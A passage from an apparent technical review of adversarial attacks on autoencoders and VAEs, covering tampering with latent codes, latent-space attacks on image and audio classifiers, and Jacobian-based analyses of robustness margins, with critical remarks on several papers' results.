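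In 2022, Kuzina and colleagues used untargeted attacks on the top layers of NVAE, and small perturbations again visibly changed the reconstructions. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* later included all of NVAE's layers in a standard latent attack and found that a different loss did considerably more damage, so the choice of layers is not the only thing that limits these attacks.

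## Changing the latent code directly

The attacks described so far alter the code by changing the encoder's input. An attacker can also change the code directly, for two purposes. One is to tamper with codes in storage or in transit so that the receiver's decoder produces the wrong image. The other is to fool a separate model, such as an image classifier, by adjusting a code until the model fails on the decoded image. This second attack uses the decoder to generate the image but doesn't test the decoder's robustness.

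### Why a small step in code space can be a large change in pixels

A budget on the pixels limits how much each pixel can change. A budget on the code doesn't, because the decoder can magnify the change. For a small shift $\Delta z$,

$$f_{\text{dec}}(z+\Delta z) - f_{\text{dec}}(z) \approx J_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta z$$

where $J_{\text{dec}}$ is the Jacobian of the decoded pixels with respect to the code. Take the simple decoder from the worked example, which sets all three pixels to the first number and ignores the second. Adding 0.1 to the first number brightens every pixel by 0.1, while adding 0.1 to the second does nothing.

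The units of a code are also arbitrary. If a plain autoencoder is changed so that the encoder divides every code by 10 and the decoder multiplies it by 10, the reconstructions stay the same, but a code budget of 0.1 now allows shifts that previously needed a budget of 1. In a VAE, the prior keeps codes at roughly the same scale, but the effect of a budget still depends on the number of coordinates. A code drawn from a standard normal prior typically has an L2 norm of about 3.2 with 10 coordinates and about 11.3 with 128, so a shift with a norm of 1 is nearly a third of the first norm and less than a tenth of the second.

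### Tampering with codes in storage or transit

In the kitten picture scenario, the attacker could alter only the sender's input. In *LatentPoison*, Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017) instead assumed an attacker who sits between the sender and the receiver and can edit the code. They encoded each CelebA face as 200 numbers and tried to add or remove a smile.

Their attacker learns a single shift $\Delta z$ in advance, adds it to codes to change the expression one way and subtracts it to change it the other way. This is a universal perturbation, one that works on many inputs, but in code space. With $y$ for the label (1 for smiling, 0 for not smiling) and $c$ for the output of a smile classifier, the attacker minimises

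$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(1-y,\; c(f_{\text{dec}}(z \pm \Delta z))\big) + \|\Delta z\|_p$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which is low here when the classifier gives the decoded face the opposite label. The L1 or L2 norm acts only as a penalty and sets no fixed limit. Creswell and colleagues say the attacker needs only the codes and the classifier's output, but following the gradient of this loss would also require access to the decoder.

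When the attack used an already trained VAE and the L2 penalty, a second classifier classified faces with added smiles as smiling with a confidence of 0.98 and faces with removed smiles as unsmiling with a confidence of 0.95, compared with 0.79 and 0.85 for untampered reconstructions. The attacked faces were therefore unusually clear-cut, which might give the attack away. The gap disappeared for removed smiles when the researchers learned the shift during the VAE's training and also trained the VAE to produce easily classified faces. The researchers write that the stealthiest attack of this kind adds smiles, but in their own figures the gap is zero for removing them. This version assumes a much more powerful attacker, who can control the training and not just edit codes.

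A receiver could also inspect the codes. If they follow a standard normal distribution, each number lies within 2.807 of zero 99.5% of the time. Creswell and colleagues calculate that a shift of 1 raises the chance of a number falling outside this range from 0.5% to 4%, and a shift of 5 raises it to 98%. The L1 penalty changes fewer numbers by larger amounts, and by this test only two of the three attacks with the L2 penalty were likely to go unnoticed. Averaging many codes would be a stronger test, because the shift is always the same. If the attacker only adds smiles, a shift of 0.3 in one number would be three standard errors of the mean over 100 codes.

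The attack doesn't reveal a fault in the decoder, which should draw a smiling face when it receives the code of one. An attacker who can change the code could also replace it with the code of an unrelated picture. Keeping the shift small matters only if someone checks the codes or has some idea of what the picture should show.

#### Variational and deterministic autoencoders

Lu and Chen (2023) describe *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* as the first study on this subject, although LatentPoison appeared six years earlier. They computed a separate perturbation for each code with ten signed gradient steps. Their untargeted attack maximised the mean squared error between the clean and attacked reconstructions, and their targeted attack minimised the error between the attacked reconstruction and an all-black image. They measured the damage with LPIPS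 and structural similarity (SSIM).

Lu and Chen attacked VAEs trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, with budgets of up to 1 for the first two datasets and 2 for CelebA. The reconstructions got steadily worse as the budget grew, and at a budget of 1 the targeted attack turned MNIST digits almost completely black. The size of the changes to the codes is unclear, because they define the budget as a Euclidean distance but clip the code without saying how this enforces a Euclidean limit. If the clipping limits each number separately, a budget of 1 allows a shift with a norm of up to 3.2 on MNIST, which is also the norm of a typical code.

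They also compared VAEs with deterministic autoencoders of the same design, whose encoders output a code directly. Both kinds used the same penalty to keep the codes close to a normal distribution. The table gives the area under the curve of SSIM against the budget for the all-black attack, where a larger area means a more robust model. The models in the table use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the penalty, which compares samples of codes with samples from the prior.

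| Dataset | Numbers in the code | Variational | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.183 | 0.203 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 0.168 | 0.170 |
| CelebA | 128 | 0.224 | 0.225 |

Lu and Chen's results are too weak to show that the noise in a VAE makes its decoder more vulnerable. They conclude that deterministic autoencoders are more robust in code space, but the difference is 11% on MNIST, only about 1% on Fashion-MNIST and 0.4% on CelebA, and they don't report how much the scores vary between training runs. That variation could be large, since the MMD version of the VAE scores 0.183 on MNIST in this table and 0.305 in another that appears to cover the same attack and settings. The step size was also 1, as large as the largest budget on MNIST, so a finer search might have found stronger attacks and changed the ranking. If anything, the argument by Willetts and colleagues about noisy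 codes would suggest that noise makes the decoder less vulnerable.

Lu and Chen found a somewhat larger effect for the $\beta$-TCVAE, a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between the numbers in its code. The penalty encourages each number to describe a separate feature of the image. When they raised the penalty's weight from 1 to 50 on MNIST, the area under the SSIM curve fell by 12%. This differs from the mixed results for $\beta$-VAEs under input attacks. Those attacks have to go through the encoder, so a model can resist one kind of attack better than the other.

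#### Training the decoder on attacked codes

Lu and Chen then tried adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. After each normal update on a batch of images, they used the signed attack to find damaging codes within a budget of 0.05. They then updated only the decoder to reconstruct the original images from these codes.

The resulting model resisted attacks much better than the normal one as measured by LPIPS, but its SSIM scores were better at small budgets and worse at larger ones. Lu and Chen attribute the worse scores to the small budget used in training. Training with a larger budget may not be a simple solution, because a large enough shift turns the code of one image into a plausible code for another, and the decoder can't be expected to return the first image from that code.

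#### Intercepted codes in semantic communication

Semantic communication systems transmit learned codes instead of the original data. *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (Xi and Zhu, 2025) proposes two attacks on these systems, and both assume the attacker can read and replace the codes. In the first, a diffusion model edits the intercepted code to match a text prompt such as "A photo of a tiger". The second needs no image generator and instead uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The attacker decodes the code, measures with CLIP how well the resulting image fits the prompt, and uses the gradient to adjust the code for a better match.

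Xi and Zhu show examples in which the decoded pictures turn into tigers, dogs or ships. The gradient attack works on four image encoders. They say that the altered codes remain statistically similar to real ones, but they report no statistics to support this and no success rates. The gradient attack's loss has no term to keep the codes looking normal.

They call for ways to check the integrity and origin of codes. A cryptographic signature would let the receiver detect any change made to a code in transit, including changes made by either of these attacks or by LatentPoison. A signature would not help against the perturbed kitten image, because the sender's own encoder produces the bad code and the sender would sign it.

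### Searching code space for adversarial images

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses the VAE from Stable Diffusion to fool an image classifier. The attacker encodes an image, changes the code and submits the decoded image to the classifier. The attacker has no access to the classifier's internals, so they compute the gradient on a substitute, called the surrogate.

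With $J$ for the surrogate's cross-entropy loss on the correct label, $t$ for a random transformation and $n$ for the number of pixel values, the attacker minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_t\Big[J\big(t(f_{\text{dec}}(z))\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max\big(|f_{\text{dec}}(z)_j - x_j| - \epsilon,\; 0\big)$$

The attack starts from the code of the original image and takes 150 steps with Adam. At each step, it decodes the code and makes four copies of the image, each with a different random size, interpolation method and crop. It then averages the loss over the four copies, another use of expectation over transformation. Every tenth step, it also slightly blurs the difference between the current and the original code and adds it back. The blur removes small artefacts that build up during the search. Blurring works here because the codes of this VAE form a grid that corresponds to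 the regions of the image.

The second term of the loss penalises pixel changes larger than the budget $\epsilon$, which is 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Shaar and colleagues use this penalty instead of clipping because clipping the image and encoding it again would alter the code, and no simple limit on the code corresponds to a limit on the pixels.

#### How well the images transfer

Shaar and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet-style images and nine classifiers, including the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it succeeded in 89.9% of cases on average, compared with 83.4% for the best rival, a pixel attack called P2FA. The advantage came from the four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The attack averaged 86.5% on these models, compared with 72.8% for the best rival. P2FA did better on every convolutional network other than the surrogate.

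They attribute the advantage to the decoder, which turns changes in the code into smooth, broad patterns. These patterns may survive resizing better than fine noise and may affect more kinds of classifier. Their frequency analysis confirms that the perturbations are smoother than those of the pixel attacks.

But the perturbations are larger. The penalty is an average over all pixel values with a weight of 10, so exceeding the budget by 5 levels everywhere adds a penalty of only about 0.2, while lowering the probability of the correct label from 1% to 0.1% improves the attack's objective by 2.3. When Shaar and colleagues varied the budget from 4 to 32 levels, the success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%, which suggests that the budget hardly restricts the attack.

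The table shows what each component contributes when ResNet-50 is the surrogate. The last column converts the reported average pixel error (PSNR) into a root-mean-square change on the 0 to 255 scale. An attack that stays within a budget of 16 cannot exceed 16 in this column.

| Version | Success rate | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode only | 10.2% | 12.8 |
| Optimise the code | 96.8% | 25.9 |
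| Optimise, with random transformations | 98.1% | 27.6 |
| Optimise, with smoothing | 82.0% | 18.1 |
| Full attack | 89.9% | 19.7 |

P2FA's typical change was 11.5. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the Latent Transfer Attack had its most impressive average, 98.4% against 79.3% for the best rival, but its typical change was 29.4, about twice the rival's. A fair test of the benefit of searching in code space would match the sizes of the perturbations. The changes were also fairly noticeable. In a study with eight participants, people took 19.0% of the attacked images for originals, compared with 11.5% for P2FA and 91.5% for clean images.

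Only the first row of the table measures the autoencoder on its own, by showing how much error the VAE introduces without any attack. The other rows show that the decoder can produce images that fool classifiers, but the decoder is working correctly when it does so. These rows don't measure how easily a small change to an input would disturb the VAE's own codes or reconstructions.

#### Labels only, and sound

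The reconstruction error is avoidable. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, decode both the original code $z_0$ and the altered code $z$, and add only the difference to the original image:

$$x' = x + f_{\text{dec}}(z) - f_{\text{dec}}(z_0)$$

The image changes only if the code changes. The attacker sees only the label that the classifier assigns. The attacker starts from a code that already fools the classifier and tries random shifts around it to estimate which direction leads deeper into the wrong class. The attacker then searches along an arc for a code that still fools the classifier but is closer to the original.

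Using the difference of two decoded images removes the reconstruction error but adds no dimensions to the search. Khine and colleagues argue that it doubles the number of dimensions, but for any one image $z_0$ is fixed and only $z$ can vary.

In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the method reached a mean L2 distortion of 12.8 after 10,000 queries, while HSJA, the best pixel attack in the comparison, reached 21.6. The method did worse in untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, where it needed a distortion of 3.1 and a pixel version of the same search needed only 1.7. Khine and colleagues sometimes prepare the first code of a targeted attack with up to 50 gradient steps on a cross-entropy loss, which an attacker who sees only the victim's labels couldn't compute on the victim itself.

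Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, train a network to shift the codes of an audio compressor so that the decoded sound fools a particular classifier. Training requires full access to that classifier, but each attack afterwards needs no search and takes less than 7 milliseconds. Targeted attacks succeeded 77.7% of the time on spoken commands and 99.8% on speaker verification.

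Speed is the clearest advantage of changing the latent code directly. On spoken commands, a rival network that alters the sound wave directly reached 93.6%. Bhattacharya and colleagues limit the shift of each number in the code to 2, but that limit doesn't measure how different the altered recordings sound, and they don't report this difference.

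## Why small input changes move the code

An attacker who edits the latent code directly decides how far it moves. An attacker who can change only the input depends on the encoder, and the encoder's Jacobian shows how far a small perturbation can move the code. This matrix, $J_{\text{enc}}$, holds the derivative of every number in the code with respect to every pixel. To a first approximation,

$$f_{\text{enc}}(x+\delta) - f_{\text{enc}}(x) \approx J_{\text{enc}}\,\delta$$

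The decoder turns the shift in the code into a shift in the reconstruction, and by the chain rule the two Jacobians multiply:

$$f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x+\delta)) - f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x)) \approx J_{\text{dec}}\,J_{\text{enc}}\,\delta$$

The error in both formulas shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size, so halving a small perturbation cuts the error to about a quarter.

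### Directions that move the code

The three-pixel encoder from the worked example is linear, which makes the first formula exact. Its Jacobian is the same matrix for every input:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A matrix usually stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values measure how much. $W$ has two, about 2.25 and 1.09, each corresponding to a direction in pixel space called a singular vector. Moving the input along a third direction, at right angles to both, does not change the code.

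| Step of length 1 in pixel space | Distance the code moves |
|---|---|
| (0.06, 0.47, −0.88) | 2.25 |
| (0.91, 0.34, 0.24) | 1.09 |
| (−0.41, 0.82, 0.41) | 0 |

The last row is the direction $(-1, 2, 1)$, scaled to length 1. An attacker with an L2 budget would follow the first row, mostly darkening the third pixel and brightening the second. With a budget of 0.1, this moves the code by 0.225, the most that any perturbation of that length can move it.

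When an encoder's code is shorter than its input, the input can change slightly in some directions without changing the code, at least to first order. An encoder that turns 784 pixels into 50 numbers has at least 734 independent directions of this kind at any given image. In a nonlinear encoder, these directions differ from image to image.

*Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* calls such encoders structurally ill-conditioned, because it treats the condition number as infinite when a matrix sends some direction to zero. (If the zero singular value is excluded, the condition number of $W$ is only 2.07.) It adds that training can make some of the other singular values very large and others close to zero.

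Large singular values make an encoder vulnerable, and the same paper notes that most attacks on autoencoders implicitly exploit them. An infinite condition number isn't enough, because an encoder that deletes one pixel and copies the rest has one but never moves the code further than the attacker moves the image.

However, compression can produce large singular values. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) study classifiers whose weight matrices are easy to compress because a few neurons or singular values dominate, in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. Suppose a matrix has 50 singular values of 1, so their squares sum to 50. If five equal singular values have the same sum of squares, each is about 3.16, and a perturbation along one of those five directions has about three times the effect. Barsbey and colleagues found that attacks exploit such directions,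 even in classifiers trained on adversarial images. A short latent code is a different kind of compression from a compressible weight matrix, so their results may not carry over to autoencoders.

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) says researchers have mostly tried to limit the large singular values, and examines whether the weakest directions of a network's intermediate layers also contribute to its vulnerability.

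### Worst-case changes and random noise

Under an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the largest shift always occurs at a corner of the box, where every pixel changes by the full 0.1. The table lists four of the eight corners for the three-pixel encoder. The other four have the opposite signs and move the code equally far.

| Perturbation | Shift of the code | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | (0.15, −0.3) | 0.335 |
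| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.3) | 0.304 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.15, 0.1) | 0.180 |
| (0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | (0.05, −0.1) | 0.112 |

The worst perturbation moves the code by 0.335, and it is also the one the targeted attack found in the worked example. Perturbations with random signs move the code by 0.233 on average, so the worst one moves it only 44% farther.

Even here, a gradient attack can miss the best corner. Suppose a maximum-damage attack on the code has reached the corner in the second row of the table. The gradient of the squared distance there has the signs $(+, -, +)$, so each further step pushes the pixels against limits they have already reached, and the attack stays 9% short of the best result. This may partly explain why Kuzina and colleagues got different perturbations from different starting points, even though they replaced the encoder with a linear approximation.

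The code moves almost equally far in the first two rows, but the simple decoder that copies the code's first number into every pixel would change each pixel by 0.15 in the first row and only 0.05 in the second.

The gap between worst-case and random changes widens as the input gets larger. Take a code of 50 numbers and assume that all the derivatives in the Jacobian have the same size $a$ but unrelated signs. As with the loss of a classifier, matched signs add up and random ones mostly cancel. An attacker can move one chosen number in the code by $\epsilon a n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values, while random signs move the whole code by only about $\epsilon a \sqrt{50n}$. The attacker's advantage is therefore at least

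$$\frac{\epsilon a n}{\epsilon a \sqrt{50 n}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{50}}$$

This is about 4 for an MNIST digit and 55 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. These figures only illustrate the trend, because the derivatives of a real encoder vary in size and follow patterns.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) notes that researchers have suspected a strong link between vulnerability and input dimension since they first identified adversarial examples. The paper varies the number of dimensions the attacker may use while keeping the input size fixed. In the example with equal derivatives, an attacker who could change only a tenth of the pixels would shift the chosen number only a tenth as far.

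Small changes to many pixels can move the code far even if the encoder doesn't amplify them. Suppose the encoder's largest singular value is 1 and the corresponding input direction weights all 784 pixels equally. Changing each pixel by 0.1 in that direction gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2.8, which moves the code by 2.8. If the VAE's standard deviation along that shift is 0.1, the code moves by 28 standard deviations.

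### A margin of safety for VAEs

Whether a shift of the code is large thus depends on the noise in the code. Camuto and colleagues turned this into a formal margin of safety. They call a model r-robust to a perturbation $\delta$ if

$$P\big(\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le r\big) > 0.5$$

For a VAE, they measure the distance from the reconstruction that the decoder makes from the mean code of the clean image. The robustness margin $R^r(x)$ is the L2 norm below which every perturbation meets this condition. Their theorem gives a lower limit for it:

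$$R^r(x) \ge \frac{\min_j \sigma_j \cdot \Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J_\mu\|_F} + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the reconstruction stays within $r$ without an attack, and $J_\mu$ is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean. The Frobenius norm $\|J_\mu\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J_\mu$, or equivalently of its squared singular values. The probit function $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ gives the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. It is 0 at $p = 0.5$ and about 1.28 at $p = 0.9$.

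Suppose the smallest standard deviation is 0.1, and 90% of the codes drawn for a clean seven decode to within $r$. Camuto and colleagues allow for the worst possible decoder, which in their argument has a flat boundary between good and bad codes, at right angles to the coordinate with the least noise. Because 90% of the draws fall on the good side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.128, from the mean. An attack that moves the mean this far toward the boundary leaves half of the draws on each side, and the VAE is no longer r-robust.

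The Jacobian then converts the distance in code space into a distance in pixels. A perturbation of length $\|\delta\|_2$ moves the mean by at most about $\|J_\mu\|_F \|\delta\|_2$. If the Frobenius norm is 2, the margin is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1.28}{2} \approx 0.064$$

This guarantee allows a change of 0.0023 per pixel when spread over an MNIST digit, about half a grey level on the 0 to 255 scale. The perturbations that Kos and colleagues used to turn digits into other digits had a mean L2 norm of 2.96, 46 times the norm allowed here. The numbers in this example do not come from a trained network, but they show how small a change such a guarantee can cover.

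The Frobenius norm gives a looser limit than necessary, because the largest singular value is enough to limit how far the mean can move. If a Jacobian has 50 equal singular values, its Frobenius norm is about seven times as large as any one of them. The difference is small for the three-pixel encoder, whose Jacobian has a Frobenius norm of 2.5 and a largest singular value of 2.25.

Rescaling the code multiplies the standard deviations and the Jacobian by the same factor, so it changes the distance between codes but not the margin.

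#### The effect of more noise

More noise increases the margin only up to a point. If the standard deviation in the example doubles to 0.2 and $p$ stays at 0.9, the margin doubles to 0.128. But noisier codes make the reconstructions vary more. If $p$ falls to 0.6, the margin drops to 0.025, and below 0.5 the VAE fails the criterion even without an attack.

Camuto and colleagues also show how large $r$ has to be to avoid this. To first order, it should exceed

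$$\sqrt{2\sum_j \sigma_j^2\, \|J_{\text{dec},j}\|_2^2}$$

where $J_{\text{dec},j}$ holds the derivatives of all the decoded pixels with respect to the code's coordinate $j$. With 50 coordinates, standard deviations of 0.1 and derivatives with an L2 norm of 4 for each coordinate, $r$ comes to 4. Doubling the noise doubles it to 8. (The paper calls this a necessary condition, but the proof only shows that it is sufficient, and a smaller $r$ may do.)

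#### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that the encoder outputs a Gaussian with independent coordinates and that the VAE is r-robust before the attack. It also assumes that the mean is a smooth function of the pixels and that the attack changes the mean but not the standard deviations.

The higher-order terms are a more serious problem because they vanish only as the perturbation becomes very small. In piecewise-linear networks, such as those with ReLU activations, these terms are zero as long as the margin lies within the linear piece that contains the clean image. Beyond that piece, the formula gives an estimate rather than a guarantee. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* avoids the problem by limiting how fast the encoder and decoder outputs can change anywhere.

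### The maximum-damage attack

To test their theory, Camuto and colleagues introduced the maximum-damage attack on VAEs. With $L$ for the budget, it solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le L} \big\|f_{\text{dec}}\big(\mu(x+\delta) + \eta \odot \sigma(x+\delta)\big) - f_{\text{dec}}(\mu(x))\big\|_2$$

The first reconstruction includes sampling noise and the second doesn't, so the distance is generally above zero even at the original image. This gives the attack a gradient to follow from the first step.

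The test used 25 images for each of several VAEs trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each attack fed the altered image to the part of the encoder that computes the mean, the part that computes the standard deviation, or both. Changing the mean did much more damage than changing the standard deviation, and accounted for most of the damage when both were changed. This supports leaving the standard deviation out of the theorem. The attacks could have an L2 norm of up to 10, or 0.36 per pixel on MNIST, so the test is better evidence about large attacks than about the small ones the theorem covers.

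Camuto and colleagues then dropped the theorem's higher-order terms and compared the resulting limit with a measured margin for five networks and 25 images. They measured the margin by starting with a large budget, running the maximum-damage attack with several restarts, and reducing the budget until more than half of the reconstructions stayed within $r$. The measured margin rose almost linearly with the limit, and the limit seemed fairly tight. A better attack could only lower the measured margin, so ignoring the higher-order terms, the true margin lies between the limit and the measured margin. Images with larger measured margins also suffered less damage under attack.

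VAEs with extra noise had larger margins, which supports the numerator of the fraction. The researchers didn't test the Jacobian as directly, because penalising its norm during training made the VAEs worse at generating images.

They relied instead on $\beta$-VAEs, in which both parts change at once. In theory, the best encoder for a $\beta$-VAE is

$$q(z|x) \propto p(z)\, p(x|z)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and the decoder alone would determine a number in the code to within a standard deviation of 0.1. If the decoder stays the same, the best encoder has a standard deviation of about 0.1 for $\beta = 1$ and about 0.3 for $\beta = 10$. When Camuto and colleagues increased $\beta$, they found that the noise rose, the Jacobian shrank and the measured margin grew. (According to captions in their appendix, the Jacobian's norm increases, but this contradicts the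 main text and is probably a slip.) A larger $\beta$ also makes clean reconstructions vary more, so the margin only helps a user who can accept the chosen $r$. This may help explain why later attacks on $\beta$-VAEs gave mixed results.

### The most damaging direction

Camuto and colleagues' margin limits the size of a harmful perturbation but doesn't identify its direction. Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, derive the direction from a matrix that they call the stochastic pullback metric tensor:

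$$G = J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$$

$J_\sigma$ is the Jacobian of the standard deviations. The name comes from geometry, where "pulling back" means measuring the distance between two points in one space by the distance between the corresponding points in another. Two images are close by this measure if their codes are close, whatever their pixels look like. For a small perturbation $\delta$, $\delta^\top G\,\delta$ is the expected squared shift of the code when the original and perturbed images receive the same random draw.

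Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation points along the eigenvector of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue, a direction that $G$ stretches without turning. For the three-pixel encoder, which has no noise, $G$ is $W^\top W$. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $W$, 5.07 and 1.18, and a third eigenvalue of zero. Its top eigenvector is the direction $(0.06, 0.47, -0.88)$ from the first table.

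Khan and Storkey's version adds the standard deviations to the linearised attack of Kuzina and colleagues, which uses only the mean. This probably makes little difference, because Camuto and colleagues found that changes in the standard deviations do little damage. The framework can also include the decoder. For an encoder without noise, replacing the distance between codes with the distance between decoded images gives $\|J_{\text{dec}} J_{\text{enc}}\,\delta\|_2^2$, so the same calculation finds the best small attack on the output.

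Khan and Storkey attacked VAEs trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA with a single step along the top eigenvector. In their examples, the inputs look almost unchanged but the reconstructions differ clearly from the originals, and the larger of two step sizes does more damage. A single step in a well-chosen direction can therefore disrupt a reconstruction. They did not compare the attack with an iterative one, and they considered only untargeted attacks and the L2 norm. Their proof that the direction is optimal holds for very small perturbations.

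It is also hard to tell how large the perturbations were. In the paper's formula, the change to the image is the step size times the eigenvalue times the eigenvector. With a step size of 0.5 and an eigenvector of length 1, the L2 norm of the change would be 2.5 for an eigenvalue of 5 and 0.5 for an eigenvalue of 1.

This affects their results for $\beta$-VAEs, which they trained with 50 values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 10 on each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. As $\beta$ rose, the largest eigenvalue fell and disrupting the reconstruction took larger steps. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the same step size produced smaller perturbations in models with larger $\beta$, which would make those models look more robust than they are. The eigenvalue also depends on the units of the code, so halving all codes cuts it to a quarter.

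Their second score, the von Neumann entropy of the eigenvalues, is meant to show whether a few directions dominate:

$$S = -\sum_k \lambda_k \log \lambda_k$$

They read high entropy as a sign that some directions dominate, but when the eigenvalues are scaled to add up to 1, high entropy means that they are more even. Two equal eigenvalues give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.33. Without this scaling, the entropy also depends on the overall size of the eigenvalues. The claim that a larger $\beta$ removes the dominant directions is therefore less well supported than the finding that the largest eigenvalue falls.

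Khan and Storkey also suggest why the decoder responds so badly to the shifted codes. The codes of the training images don't fill the prior evenly, which leaves regions where the decoder had little or no training. If an attack moves a code into such a region, the decoder can output almost anything.

### How far the linear account goes

The Jacobian at the clean image can give a poor estimate of how much a large attack changes the code. Suppose a number in the code is $z = \tanh(u)$, where $u$ is a weighted sum of the pixels and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. If the clean image has $u = 0$, the slope is 1, so the estimate is that raising $u$ by 2 raises $z$ by 2, but $z$ actually rises by 0.96. If the clean image has $u = -2$, the slope is 0.07, so the estimate for the same change is 0.14, but $z$ again rises by 0.96, nearly seven times the estimate.

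The second case is more dangerous for anyone judging a model by its Jacobian, because a small slope at the clean image can hide a steep one nearby. An iterative attack can find the steep part because it recomputes the gradient at every step, and its total effect is roughly the sum of many small linear ones:

$$f_{\text{enc}}(x_T) - f_{\text{enc}}(x_0) \approx \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} J_{\text{enc}}(x_t)\,(x_{t+1} - x_t)$$

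The linear account explains each step, but the Jacobian at the start doesn't determine the Jacobians further along.

The experiments are consistent with this explanation. When Sabour and colleagues kept the Jacobian fixed, their attack on a classifier fell far short of its target activations. Kuzina and colleagues' linearised attack did disrupt reconstructions, but it didn't need to reach a particular code. Tabacof and colleagues found a nearly linear trade-off between distortion and similarity to the target, but this isn't conclusive because they optimised a new perturbation for each point on the curve.

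Camuto and colleagues, Kuzina and colleagues, and Khan and Storkey do not compare the shift that the clean Jacobian predicts with the shift that a strong multi-step attack achieves. This comparison would be easy to run and would show, at each budget, whether a small Jacobian reflects real robustness or only a flat region around the clean image.

### What the code keeps and what it discards

An autoencoder has to discard most of its input, and the features it keeps are not necessarily the meaningful ones. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* quotes an early ambition for VAEs, that they should capture "semantically meaningful" factors of variation, and argues that attacks call this ambition into question.

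The three-pixel encoder shows how the assumption can fail both ways. Adding $0.2 \times (-1, 2, 1)$ to the input $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ gives $(0.3, 0.9, 0.7)$. The two inputs look different but have the same code. The input $(0.6, 0.6, 0.4)$ is much closer to the original, yet its code is as far from the original's code as the budget of 0.1 allows. The short code limits how many directions the encoder can respond to, but those directions may not be the ones a person would consider important.

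Training does influence the choice. *NAE* (2026), a paper on a new type of autoencoder, shows that reconstructing slightly perturbed images constrains the combined Jacobian, $M = J_{\text{dec}} J_{\text{enc}}$. If the perturbations average zero and have covariance $\Sigma$, the expected squared error is approximately

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big((I - M)\,\Sigma\,(I - M)^\top\big)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The second term is small if the autoencoder passes on the variation in its input unchanged. With a short code it can't do this in every direction, so it does best to keep the directions in which the images vary most.

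But the amount of variation in pixel values doesn't measure meaning. A slight change in lighting alters nearly every pixel of a photograph, while the stroke that turns a one into a seven alters only a few. The term is also an average, and an attacker looks for the worst case. With equal noise in every pixel, each direction that the autoencoder drops adds 1 to the sum in the penalty, and a direction that it stretches tenfold can add as little as 81. For an MNIST autoencoder with a code of 50 numbers, the dropped directions add at least 734, so one direction stretched tenfold could increase the penalty by only about 11%.

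## When weak gradients make an autoencoder look robust

Large singular values let a small perturbation change the code a lot, but the attacker still has to find that perturbation. If the gradient that reaches the pixels is very weak, or reflects only some of the network's vulnerabilities, the attack can end with a poor perturbation and make the autoencoder look more robust than it is.

### How the gradient weakens on its way to the input

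An attacker computes the gradient by backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works back through the layers to the input. For an autoencoder with $n$ layers, let $J_k$ be the Jacobian of layer $k$ and $e$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the reconstruction. The gradient for the pixels is then

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_n^\top e$$

Any shrinking compounds across layers. If ten layers each shrink the gradient signal in the same direction to a tenth of its size, only a ten-billionth of it reaches the pixels.

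Even shrinking hardly affects a signed attack, which ignores the overall scale of the gradient. Uneven shrinking does affect it. Take two layers, each with two inputs and two outputs:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the matrix $A$ leaves the first direction unchanged and scales the second by 0.01, while $B$ does the reverse. Both have a condition number of 100. Applying $A$ and then $B$ scales both directions by 0.01, so the combined condition number is 1 and the signed steps stay the same. Applying $A$ twice leaves the first direction unchanged and scales the second by 0.0001, which gives a condition number of 10,000. If a pixel affects both directions, the first will then almost always determine whether the attack brightens or darkens it.

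The Jacobians in the gradient also determine how far a small perturbation moves the reconstruction, so a direction with a weak gradient also has a weak effect, at least while the perturbation is small. In a linear autoencoder, weak gradients would mean the model is robust. They are misleading only if the network is much more sensitive elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

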